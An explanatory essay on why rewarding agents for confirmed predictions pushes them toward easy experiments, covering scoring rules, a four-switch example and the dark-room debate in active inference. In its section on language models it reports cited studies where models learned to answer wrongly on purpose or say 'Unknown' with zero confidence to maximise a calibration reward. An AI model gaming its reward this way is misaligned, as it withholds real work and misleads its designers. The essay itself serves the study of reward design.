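# Easy-experiment selection when agents are paid for confirmed predictions

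## An agent that chooses its experiments and is paid for its predictions

A prediction reward depends only on how well an agent's stated prediction matched the result of an experiment. The agent can be a person, but in machine learning it is a computer program, and the reward is a number that training adjusts the program to increase. An experiment is any action the agent takes to see its result, such as heating a metal bar or running a piece of code with one option changed. Designers use prediction rewards because they want agents to learn how a system works, and a correct prediction is some evidence that the agent has done so. This causes a problem when the agent also picks its own experiments, because it can then get the highest reward by running those whose results it already knows.

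### The loop

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, wrote the cycle of experiment and prediction in the notation of probability theory. BoxingGym is a set of ten simulated scientific problems on which they tested language models, the programs behind chatbots. In one of the problems a disease spreads through a population at an unknown rate. Call the unknown rate $\theta$, the experiment $d$ and its result $y$. With a payment added, one round goes like this:

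1. The agent starts with beliefs about the system, in the form of a probability $p(\theta)$ for each possible rate.
2. It picks an experiment $d$, for instance counting the infected on day ten.
3. It states a prediction, which is a probability for each possible count. To get it, the agent works out what each rate would imply and averages over the rates, giving more weight to those it finds more probable: $p(y \mid d) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, d)$.
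4. It runs the experiment and sees the actual count.
5. A formula that the designer fixed in advance compares the prediction with the count, and the agent receives the resulting score as its payment.
6. The agent revises its beliefs in the light of the count and goes back to step 2.

Gandhi and colleagues used the cycle as a test, but other researchers have built the reward for prediction into training. In *WMLLM* (2026), a method for training language models on optimization problems, the model must predict the consequences of its own candidate solution before trying it, and the reward depends partly on the prediction error. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a language model to predict the next state of its environment after an action, usually with a reward of one or zero depending on how close the prediction was. The method also keeps only a sample of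 the examples that are "too easy" to learn, so that training concentrates on predictions that are not trivial.

### Why pay for predictions of experiments

A designer could instead reward the agent for fitting a record of past observations. Records are easy to obtain, and the fit is simple to measure. But a model can fit a record almost perfectly without capturing the structure that produced it.

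In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in solar systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force grows with the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The researchers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none looked anything like Newton's law. With a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, they recovered the correct law every time.

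The failure is not inevitable. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a network given a long run of past positions fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did, while one given only two past positions arrived at a Newtonian model. But an ellipse and a force law can both predict an undisturbed orbit, so the designer can't tell from a good score on recorded orbits which of them the network has. Only the force law also predicts what happens when somebody interferes with the system, for example by doubling the sun's mass.

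An intervention is an experiment that changes something in the system instead of only watching it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) writes $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ when one sees $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ for its probability when one makes $x$ happen. A shop's records may show how much it sold at each price it has charged, but those records alone do not show what would happen if it doubled the price tomorrow, because earlier price rises may have come when customers had other reasons to buy more or less. Pearl argues that a larger record does not help. An analyst who already knows which other factors influence both price and sales can sometimes calculate the effect from records, but that knowledge has to come from outside the data. An agent that sets the price itself and watches the sales does not need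 that knowledge.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result that supports the designer more directly. They measure an agent's regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If regret stays small across a large enough set of interventions, an outside observer can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, showing which variables influence which and with what probabilities. At zero regret, the reconstruction is exact for almost all decision problems of the kind they study. So an agent must know something about the causes to do well under all those interventions. The result depends heavily on the size of the set, because the proof uses the agent's decisions under every mixture of "local" interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the state of the others. The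 theorem therefore does not cover an agent that has done well on three or four interventions of its own choosing.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that models with different inner workings can make similar predictions about interventions. It therefore judges its agents by their predictions for new experiments and does not test whether they found the one true mechanism.

Philosophers of science have a version of the designer's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces it to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes should impress only the ignorant. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why many people side with Whewell. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites them back and guesses the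 hundredth. Another predicts all hundred beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both now assert the same sequence, yet most people would trust the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss far more, since she seems to have a reliable method.

John Maynard Keynes replied that the timing itself adds no support. On his account, a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds, and those grounds are what support it. A designer can accept this and still pay for predictions, because the designer cares about the agent's grounds but cannot observe them directly. Karl Popper's view poses a greater problem for the scheme, because he would count a confirmation only if the prediction was risky, meaning that anyone without the theory would have expected a different result. A payment for correct predictions does not include this condition unless the designer adds it.

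### Beliefs, surprise and scores

A bag with two coins can illustrate the remaining terms. One coin is fair and the other has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it.

A hypothesis is a claim about how the system works, here "the coin is fair" or "the coin is two-headed". The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the experiment, which is 1/2 for each coin. The posterior is its probability afterwards. If the toss lands heads, the posterior of the two-headed coin is 2/3, because that coin produces heads twice as often as the fair one. If the toss lands tails, that posterior is zero. The predictive distribution is the probabilities the agent gives to the possible results before running the experiment. For the first toss it is 75% heads and 25% tails, the average of what the two hypotheses imply.

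Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent had given to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so heads brings 0.42 bits of surprise and tails brings 2. Entropy is the average surprise that a distribution leads one to expect, and it measures how uncertain the distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

A result that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first toss of a coin from the bag has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

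A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and a result into a score. It is proper if honest reporting maximizes the expected score. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus gives an example of an improper rule, which pays forecasters whatever probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% earns 0.72 on average, while one who exaggerates their confidence that it won't by saying 5% earns 0.80.

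The two most commonly used proper rules are the log score and the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits to Good (1952) and Brier (1950). The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, or minus the surprise. A forecaster who said 75% heads scores −0.42 on heads and −2 on tails. The best possible score is 0, and there is no worst finite score, because giving 0% to something that then happens scores −∞. The Brier score is the squared error of the stated probability. The same forecaster scores $(0.75 - 1)^2 = 0.0625$ on heads and $(0.75 - 0)^2 = 0.5625$ on tails.

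Lower Brier scores are better, so a training reward has to use the negative of the score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, where they trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, each with a different proper scoring rule. The copies trained on the Brier score and the log score each ended with the best result on their own score, although the gaps were small. Honest reporting gives the best expected score under both rules, but they penalize errors differently.

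KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected loss in log score from using one distribution when another is correct:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p$ is the correct distribution and $q$ the one in use. If the coin from the bag is in fact the fair one, an agent that goes on predicting 75% heads loses 0.21 bits per toss, on average, against an agent that predicts 50%.

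Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of cases in which the result the agent called most likely occurred. An agent that always favours heads on the first toss from the bag will be right 75% of the time, whether it puts the probability of heads at 51% or 99%, so accuracy gives it no reason to state the right probability.

### A device with four switches

A small device with a lamp and four switches lets us compare different rewards on the same problem. The device follows either rule A or rule B, which are equally likely at the start, and it never changes rules. The agent knows how often each switch lights the lamp under each rule, but not which rule the device follows.

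| Switch | Lamp lights under rule A | Lamp lights under rule B | Overall, before any press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Deciding | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Partial | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Each press is both an experiment and an intervention, because the agent changes the position of a switch rather than only watching the lamp. The last column shows the agent's predictive distribution for the first press, which for the partial switch is the average of 90% and 50%.

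A curious person who wanted to know how the device works would start with the deciding switch, because one press shows which rule is in force. The partial switch gives weaker evidence, since a lit lamp is some evidence for A and a dark one is stronger evidence for B. The known switch always lights the lamp, and the coin switch has an uncertain result but the same chance of lighting the lamp under both rules, so pressing either one reveals nothing about which rule is in force. Before the first press, though, the agent predicts a 50% chance of a lit lamp for the deciding switch, the same as for the coin switch. A payment based only on the prediction and the result therefore can't distinguish between these two switches on that press.

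Whether a prediction reward leads an agent to the deciding switch depends on what the score is compared with and who picks the experiment.

A designer can pay an agent according to its raw score or first compare that score with the score of another forecast. Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same chance, and its Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Gandhi and colleagues compare a model's error with the error of a forecast made from the prior alone, before any experiment.

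The language models that Turtel and colleagues trained did not control the second, because the researchers supplied the questions. In *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents study computer workflows with four or six on/off options, similar to the device above. They choose which combinations to measure on a limited budget, but must then predict the outcome of every combination. The evaluator scores the effects that those predictions imply for each option in every setting of the others. In *WMLLM*, the model predicts the result of an action it chose itself. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which also scores an agent on predictions it makes before acting, lists what the agent should try to predict among its open questions.

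## Why prediction rewards select experiments with known results

In every round, an agent that maximizes its log score chooses which experiment to run and which probabilities to state for the result. A proper scoring rule gives it a reason to state those probabilities honestly. An honest agent's expected score is highest for the experiment whose result it is most certain about, so it will choose that experiment.

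### What an honest agent expects to earn

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the agent gives to result $y$ of some experiment, and $q(y)$ the probability that it states. It earns $\log_2 q(y)$ if $y$ occurs, so by its own beliefs its expected score is

$$\sum_y p(y) \log_2 q(y) = -H(p) - D(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the KL divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the agent does best by stating what it believes. Its expected score is then $-H(p)$, minus the entropy of the result. It can raise this score only by choosing a different experiment, so it picks the one with the lowest entropy, whose result it is most certain of. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same observation about human experts, whose expected log score is higher when their beliefs have lower entropy. Since the log score is minus the surprise, an agent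 that minimizes its expected surprise has the same incentive.

If the agent is certain of an experiment's result, its expected score is 0, the highest possible, but it learns nothing from the experiment. The predictive distribution is an average over the hypotheses, so it can give 100% to one result only if every hypothesis the agent considers possible does too. Seeing that result therefore doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis. An experiment with a very uncertain result can also teach the agent nothing, as the coin switch shows.

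This calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that is certain of a false prediction will score −∞. If $p$ stands for the true frequencies instead, the same formula gives the average score the agent actually receives, and the KL divergence is the amount by which its errors lower that score. Training on actual scores therefore favours experiments whose results are regular and which the agent already predicts well. The easiest way to find one is to repeat an experiment that has come out the same way many times.

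### Why a proper rule does not prevent this

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if only the honest forecast of an observation maximizes the expected score. This definition only compares forecasts of the same observation, so a strictly proper rule can still give much higher scores on some questions than on others.

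Two honest weather forecasters work in different places. One works in a desert and correctly gives a 1% chance of rain every day, so her expected log score is −0.08 bits per day. The other works where it rains on half of all days, with no detectable pattern, and his expected score is −1 bit per day. Neither can raise their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. But if their employer pays them by score and lets them choose where to work, both will choose the desert.

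Replacing the log score with another proper rule doesn't solve the problem. For any rule, let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an agent that believes $p$ and states it. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that $G$ is convex for every proper rule, meaning that its value at a mixture of two distributions is never above the weighted average of its values at each. Waghmare and Ziegel give the result in terms of $-G$, which they call the entropy of the rule. They state that, under mild conditions, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a concave entropy function. Any uncertain prediction is a mixture of certain ones. For example, a 50% chance of a lit lamp is an equal mixture of "certainly lit" and "certainly dark", so its expected score can't be higher than the average of theirs. $G$ therefore always reaches its highest value at a prediction that gives one result a probability of 1.

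*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) defines entropy for losses in general as the smallest expected loss that someone with given beliefs can achieve. For a yes-or-no result with probability $p$, the entropy of the Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Accuracy is not strictly proper, but the same definition applies to it. The lowest achievable error rate is one minus the probability of the most likely result, which is also zero when the result is certain.

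Proper scoring rules can still rank uncertain experiments differently. Suppose an agent can choose between a fair coin and a wheel that stops on one segment 80% of the time and on each of four others 5% of the time. The coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the wheel 1.12 bits, so an agent scored by the log rule prefers the coin. Under the Brier score, with squared errors summed over all possible results, the expected loss is 0.5 for the coin and 0.35 for the wheel, so the agent prefers the wheel. Under both rules, however, an experiment with a known result has a better expected score than any uncertain one.

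### The scores of the four switches

The table below gives the expected payment for the first press of each switch on the device, for an agent that reports honestly. Higher is better for the log score and accuracy, and lower is better for the Brier loss.

| Switch | Chance of a lit lamp | Expected log score (bits) | Expected Brier loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
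| Coin | 50% | −1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Deciding | 50% | −1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Partial | 70% | −0.881 | 0.21 | 70% |

For the partial switch, the log score is $0.7 \log_2 0.7 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3 = -0.881$ and the Brier loss is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. All three measures rank the known switch first and the partial switch second. The deciding switch, which a curious person would press first, ties for last with the coin switch.

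The agent expects to lose one bit on either switch, even though one press would make the deciding switch predictable and no amount of study would make the coin switch predictable.

### Does planning ahead help?

An agent that plans several rounds ahead has some reason to accept a poor score now in order to predict better later. Because $G$ is convex, learning which rule applies cannot lower the expected score on later presses of a given switch, and it can raise that score a great deal. For example, after one press of the deciding switch, the agent can predict the result of every further press of it with certainty.

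Suppose the agent plays ten rounds and maximizes its total log score. If it presses the known switch every time, it scores 0, which is the highest possible total because no single score is above 0. Any plan that includes a press with an uncertain result has a lower expected total. The agent therefore presses the known switch all ten times and ends with the same 50% belief in rule A that it started with, as it would after a thousand rounds.

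If the designer removes the known switch, the best plan becomes pressing the deciding switch ten times. This earns −1 bit, because the agent loses one bit on the first press and nothing on the other nine. By comparison, ten presses of the coin switch earn −10 bits on average, and ten presses of the partial switch earn about −8.1, since the lamp stays partly random even after the agent has a good idea of the rule. The agent now learns the rule in the first round, but it spends the remaining nine repeating an experiment whose result it knows. If the device had some other unknown feature, such as a fifth switch that worked only in the cold, the agent would have no reason to investigate it, because it accepts losses to gain information only until it can predict one result with certainty.

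An agent that plans only one round ahead starts with the partial switch instead, at −0.881. If the first press leaves the lamp dark, the agent moves to the deciding switch, because rule B then has a probability of 5/6 and the agent can guess fairly well what that switch will do. If the lamp keeps lighting, the agent moves to the deciding switch after three presses. So it does run the most informative experiment, but only once it can largely predict the result.

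Removing every experiment with a known result is difficult in practice, and one whose result is almost known can be enough to stop the agent from learning. Suppose the known switch lights the lamp 99% of the time under both rules. The agent then loses 0.081 bits per press on average, or 0.81 bits over ten presses, which is less than the one bit it would lose by finding out the rule. The deciding switch becomes the better choice only when there are thirteen or more rounds to play. Whether a far-sighted agent explores therefore depends on how many rounds it expects to play and how well it can already predict the result of its easiest experiment.

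### Making a result certain

So far the designer has fixed both the list of possible results and the behaviour of the device. An agent with more freedom can make a result certain even if it can't at first predict the result of any experiment.

One method is to make the prediction vague. In the disease problem from BoxingGym, the number of people infected on day ten is hard to predict, but "at least one person" may be almost certain. The entropy of a summary of a result is never higher than the entropy of the result. On the device, the extreme case is the prediction "the lamp will be lit or dark", which is correct for every switch. A designer can rule this out by fixing the list of results in advance, but an agent that also chooses its instruments can get the same effect by picking a thermometer that reads only "hot" or "cold".

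A proper scoring rule penalizes vague probabilities but not vague descriptions of the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The first is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply, while the second is poorly calibrated but much more useful. A reward for calibration alone would favour the first forecaster, but the average Brier score favours the second, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, because both answer the same hundred questions. The second would lose this advantage if the first could replace those questions with "Will one of these cardinals become pope?"

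The agent can also act on the system to make its prediction true. If it controls the heater and predicts that a metal bar will reach 80 degrees, it can keep heating the bar until it does. On the device, it could unscrew the bulb and predict that the lamp will stay dark whichever switch it presses. Each prediction would then get the maximum score, but the agent would no longer learn anything about the rule from pressing the switches.

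*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses a related danger in training, where a reward model evaluates possible actions by predicting their outcomes. It warns that if predictions can influence which action is taken, training would push the system towards actions that are easy to predict rather than actions the developers want. It proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other, so that one gains only what another loses. An easily predicted action then gives no predictor an advantage, because all of them predict it well.

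### Evidence from language models

The choice of questions can greatly affect a forecaster's score. A forecaster who knows only how often an event occurs, and always states that base rate $b$, has an expected Brier score of $b(1-b)$. Paleka and colleagues use this to show that Brier scores are not comparable across questions with different base rates. They imagine a test with 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the coin tosses, and scores about 0.125 overall. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, and scores about 0.1, which looks significantly better.

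Both of these forecasters are skilled and must answer all 100 questions. A third forecaster with no skill beyond the base rates, but allowed to answer only the rare-event questions, would score 0.0475 and beat them both. This hypothetical calculation shows that selecting questions can improve a score more than forecasting much better does. Forecasting platforms that let people pick their questions have to account for this.

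In the study by Turtel and colleagues, training with proper rules improved the forecasts of a model that had no such choice. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 news questions, using a different proper rule for each copy, and tested them on 965 others. All five improved on the untrained model's Brier score of 0.186, scoring between 0.165 and 0.173. Always answering 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved to "yes", would score 0.204. The main comparison used one training run per rule, and several of the researchers work for the company whose software built the questions, so small differences between the rules deserve little weight.

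The model made eight forecasts for each question, and the training method rewarded each forecast according to how far its score was above or below the average of the eight. An easy question raises all eight scores together, so it brings no advantage. If the model instead chose its own question in each attempt, the attempts with easy questions would score above the average, and training would make such choices more frequent.

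Something close to this has happened in research on confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer a question and state the probability that their answer was correct. The researchers supplied the questions, but each model chose its answer, and therefore the event on which its confidence would be scored. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem. If it tries its best and honestly states 60%, its expected log score is −0.97 bits. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it scores 0.

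The models learned to do the latter. With a reward for correct answers alone, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 solved 95.4% of the easy problems in a set of mathematics questions. With only the log score it solved 0.01%, and with only the Brier score 0.03%. It gave responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A second model, Qwen 3, declined to answer between 94% and 99.9% of questions under these two rewards, depending on the dataset and on which model judged the responses. The collapse also occurred in a third model, Google's Gemma 4. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to make empty predictions with certain results when the reward allows them, although these models were not choosing experiments.

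Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, anticipated this problem and proposed adding a bonus of 1 for a correct answer to the Brier reward. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. In their experiment on questions that required combining several texts, the combined reward led to 62.1% correct answers, compared with 63.0% for the bonus alone, and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03.

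The size of the bonus matters. Tan and colleagues calculated that if the Brier term counts double, a model scores better on average by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With a log score in natural logarithms and a bonus of 1, the threshold is about 65%. On one set of questions, doubling the Brier term reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The larger relative drop on hard questions suggests that the model was choosing which ones to give up on, though the same reward barely changed its accuracy on the easy mathematics problems.

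The bonus works because the designer knows which answers are correct and wants more of them. It rules out deliberately wrong predictions, but it does not stop the agent from choosing easy experiments. If the agent names the more likely result of each switch, its expected combined reward is 1 for the known switch, 0.49 for the partial switch and 0.25 for each of the other two, so it still does best by pressing the known switch.

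A brief search found no published test of a trained agent that chooses its own experiments and is rewarded only for predicting their results. *WMLLM* comes close. Its model predicts the results of its own candidate solutions, but prediction error is only part of the reward. In *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022), a program called the controller invents its own experiments, but it gets more reward when a result changes the predictions of a second program, the model. After a short initial phase, the controller's reward declined steadily because it became harder to invent experiments that surprised the model. If the controller had been rewarded for correct predictions instead, its reward would have risen as its experiments became easier to predict, and it would have had no reason to look for new ones.

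## The dark-room problem in active inference

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a similar problem in living creatures. According to the free-energy principle, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms survive by keeping their surprise low. If that were all they did, they should find the most predictable place they can and stay there. Defenders of the theory have given two main answers: creatures have expectations that such a place would violate, and they also seek information.

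### The free-energy principle

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define surprise as before, but the outcomes are now an organism's sensations, including those from inside its body. A body temperature of 37°C is unsurprising for a person, and one of 30°C is very surprising and dangerous.

An organism can't calculate its surprise directly. Let $y$ be what it senses and $\theta$ the hidden cause, so that $y$ might be a brightness in the eye and $\theta$ a lamp or the sun. To find the probability of $y$, the organism would have to add up the contributions of every possible cause, and there are far too many. The theory therefore has it minimize a different quantity, the variational free energy:

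$$F = D(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid y)) - \log_2 p(y).$$

Here $q(\theta)$ is the organism's belief about the cause and $p(\theta \mid y)$ is the exact posterior. The last term is the surprise. Since a KL divergence is never negative, $F$ is never smaller than the surprise, so an organism that keeps $F$ low also keeps its surprise low. It can reduce $F$ by revising its belief, which brings $q$ closer to the posterior, or by acting, which changes what it senses. Active inference is the part of the theory that explains action this way. According to predictive processing, a related family of theories, the mind's main aim is to minimize prediction error, the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations.

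### A room with nothing in it

A dark, silent room produces the same sensations from one moment to the next. Someone who expects those sensations will never be surprised, yet people and animals play and explore instead of looking for such rooms. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate about this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

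The dark room is like the known switch on the device, except that the occupant predicts sensations instead of the lamp. Nothing in the room is surprising, and the occupant learns nothing there. An organism that only minimizes expected surprise would choose the room for the same reason that an agent paid by log score would choose the known switch.

Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict because it grows steadily until the occupant dies. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, take this point from the philosopher Colin Klein to answer the suggestion that hunger would soon drive the occupant out. If only surprise matters, the theory still has to explain why a predictable hunger would make anyone get up. Klein (2020) observes in *Predictive Processing*, a later note on the debate, that the theory has no desires, drives or reward signals with which to explain this.

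### Creatures that expect light and food

Friston answers that whether a dark room is surprising depends on the creature in it. In the dialogue, he distinguishes the entropy of the sensory signals alone, which is low in the dark, from the average surprise of a creature with a particular model of the world. By "model" he means everything that shapes the creature's expectations, including its body and the wiring of its brain. A football fan who arrives at an empty stadium receives a very uniform signal but is surprised because they expected a match. Some animals evolved in caves and do stay in the dark, but humans evolved to expect light, food and company, so a dark room surprises them and they leave. When the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later repeated the objection, a review of the book *Active Inference* gave essentially the same answer.

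This answer can be tested on the device by giving the agent a fixed expectation about the lamp and measuring surprise against it. If the agent expects a dark lamp 99% of the time, the known switch produces 6.64 bits of surprise per press, more than any other switch, so the agent avoids it. If it expects a lit lamp 99% of the time, the known switch produces 0.01 bits and the agent keeps pressing it. If it expects light and dark equally often, every switch produces 1 bit. In all three cases the coin switch and the deciding switch produce the same average surprise, because each lights the lamp half the time. An expectation can therefore make an agent leave a particular room without giving it any reason to investigate anything. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, regard the dark room as a misunderstanding about the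 word "surprise" and treat the motive for exploration as a separate question.

Critics also object that the answer puts the desired behaviour into the expectations by hand. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, each of which sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first assigns probabilities by thinking about light and solid objects, and it crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. All four minimize surprise, so the principle alone isn't enough to predict what a robot will do.

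Friston replied that only one of the possible models has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The theorist then doesn't have to invent the expectations, but Clark doubted that this criterion picks out a single model. Many species live in the same wood, and he could not see what would make one of them the optimal inhabitant. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history to set its expectations, so its designer has to choose them.

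Sun and Firestone turned the objection into a dilemma. They argue that the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there is either false, because people make no such prediction, or trivially true, because a theorist can invent a matching prediction for any behaviour. A theorist could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, Skinner said that they were reinforcing themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then no longer explained anything.

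### Expectations that resist evidence

A creature can remove a mismatch between its prediction and the world by changing either one. If it expects light and finds itself in the dark, it can leave or adjust its expectation. A good learner would learn to expect the dark within a few days, so Friston's answer works only if some expectations resist evidence. Sun and Firestone doubt that any could resist it in the right way. Even "I drink when I'm thirsty" doesn't hold when someone is fasting, on hunger strike or aware that the water is unsafe.

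Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that predictions differ in precision, which is the brain's confidence in them. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth. During a famine the body keeps predicting an adequate level of glucose, and the creature reduces the resulting error by looking for food. Van de Cruys and colleagues call such predictions optimistic. Other predictions gain precision through habit or through learning from parents and peers, and a hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily outweigh those about the body. People can also revise their predictions, as when a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics finds that she isn't and changes her view of herself.

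They add that ordinary psychology is just as circular when it explains gifts to charity by a desire to be charitable. They argue that their own theory is testable because, once a researcher specifies an organism, its environment and its initial expectations, the organism's behaviour must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need. People would still leave it. To explain this, the theory needs further optimistic predictions, about seeing friends or going hiking, and what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. So the theory still relies on desires, but calls them predictions. It also has trouble with pessimistic predictions. A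 person who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them. But if people act to make their predictions come true, the prediction should make them drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should encourage them.

The mathematics of active inference supports Sun and Firestone on desires. Researchers represent an agent's goals as a "prior preference", a probability distribution over outcomes. Sajid and colleagues derive this distribution from an ordinary utility function, and they accept that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference, or the reverse. A 99% preference for a lit lamp is equivalent to a reward that is $\ln 99$, about 4.6, higher when the lamp is lit than when it is dark. An agent can have this preference while correctly forecasting that the lamp will stay dark. Separating preference from forecast also handles the drinking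 example, since the person forecasts a bad evening and prefers a good one. But the theory then has two kinds of state, so it no longer replaces desires with predictions.

Sajid and colleagues describe a version of active inference in which the agent learns which outcomes it can achieve, and these become its preferences. This partly answers the complaint about expectations put in by hand, but it could make the dark-room problem worse, because an agent that starts out in a dark room achieves only darkness and would learn to prefer it.

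Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, examined the problem with a simulated agent. They trace it mainly to a long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. On their view an agent's model need not be accurate, and an inaccuracy can be useful, as when an agent predicts enough glucose during a famine. This may well be right about animals, but it doesn't help a designer who rewards an agent for predictions in order to get an accurate model.

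### Expected free energy

The other main answer to the dark room gives the agent a reason to look for information. An agent that plans ahead doesn't yet know what it will observe, so active inference ranks its possible actions by their expected free energy, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split this quantity into two terms. For a single experiment $d$, in the notation used so far, it is

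$$G(d) = -\sum_y p(y \mid d) \log_2 \tilde p(y) \;-\; \sum_y p(y \mid d)\, D(p(\theta \mid y, d) \,\|\, p(\theta)).$$

In the first term, $p(y \mid d)$ is the agent's predictive distribution for the experiment and $\tilde p(y)$ is its preference, which is the same for every experiment. The term is the expected surprise measured against the preference, and it is small when the agent forecasts the results it prefers. Its negative is the extrinsic value of the experiment.

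The second term contains the epistemic value. For each possible result, the KL divergence measures how much the agent's belief about the hidden cause would change, and the sum averages this over the results. This average is the expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 as a measure of the worth of an experiment. Because of the minus sign, a more informative experiment has a lower $G$. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a review, adds a separate term for information about the fixed parameters of the agent's model. The number of bits is the same whether the device's rule is treated as a hidden state or a parameter.

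One press of the deciding switch moves the agent's belief in rule A from 50% to either 0% or 100%, a gain of 1 bit. The partial switch moves it to 64% if the lamp lights and 17% if it doesn't, an average gain of 0.15 bits. The table gives $G$ for an agent with no preference between a lit and a dark lamp, and for one with a 99% preference for a lit lamp.

| Switch | Epistemic value (bits) | $G$ with flat preferences | $G$ with a 99% preference for light |
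|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Coin | 0 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Deciding | 1 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Partial | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.86 |

With flat preferences, the first term is 1 for every switch because each result has a preferred probability of one half. Epistemic value alone then determines the choice, and the agent presses the deciding switch. On the first press, none of the log score, the Brier score and accuracy ranked that switch above the coin switch. Sajid and colleagues report similar information-seeking in simulated agents without a reward signal.

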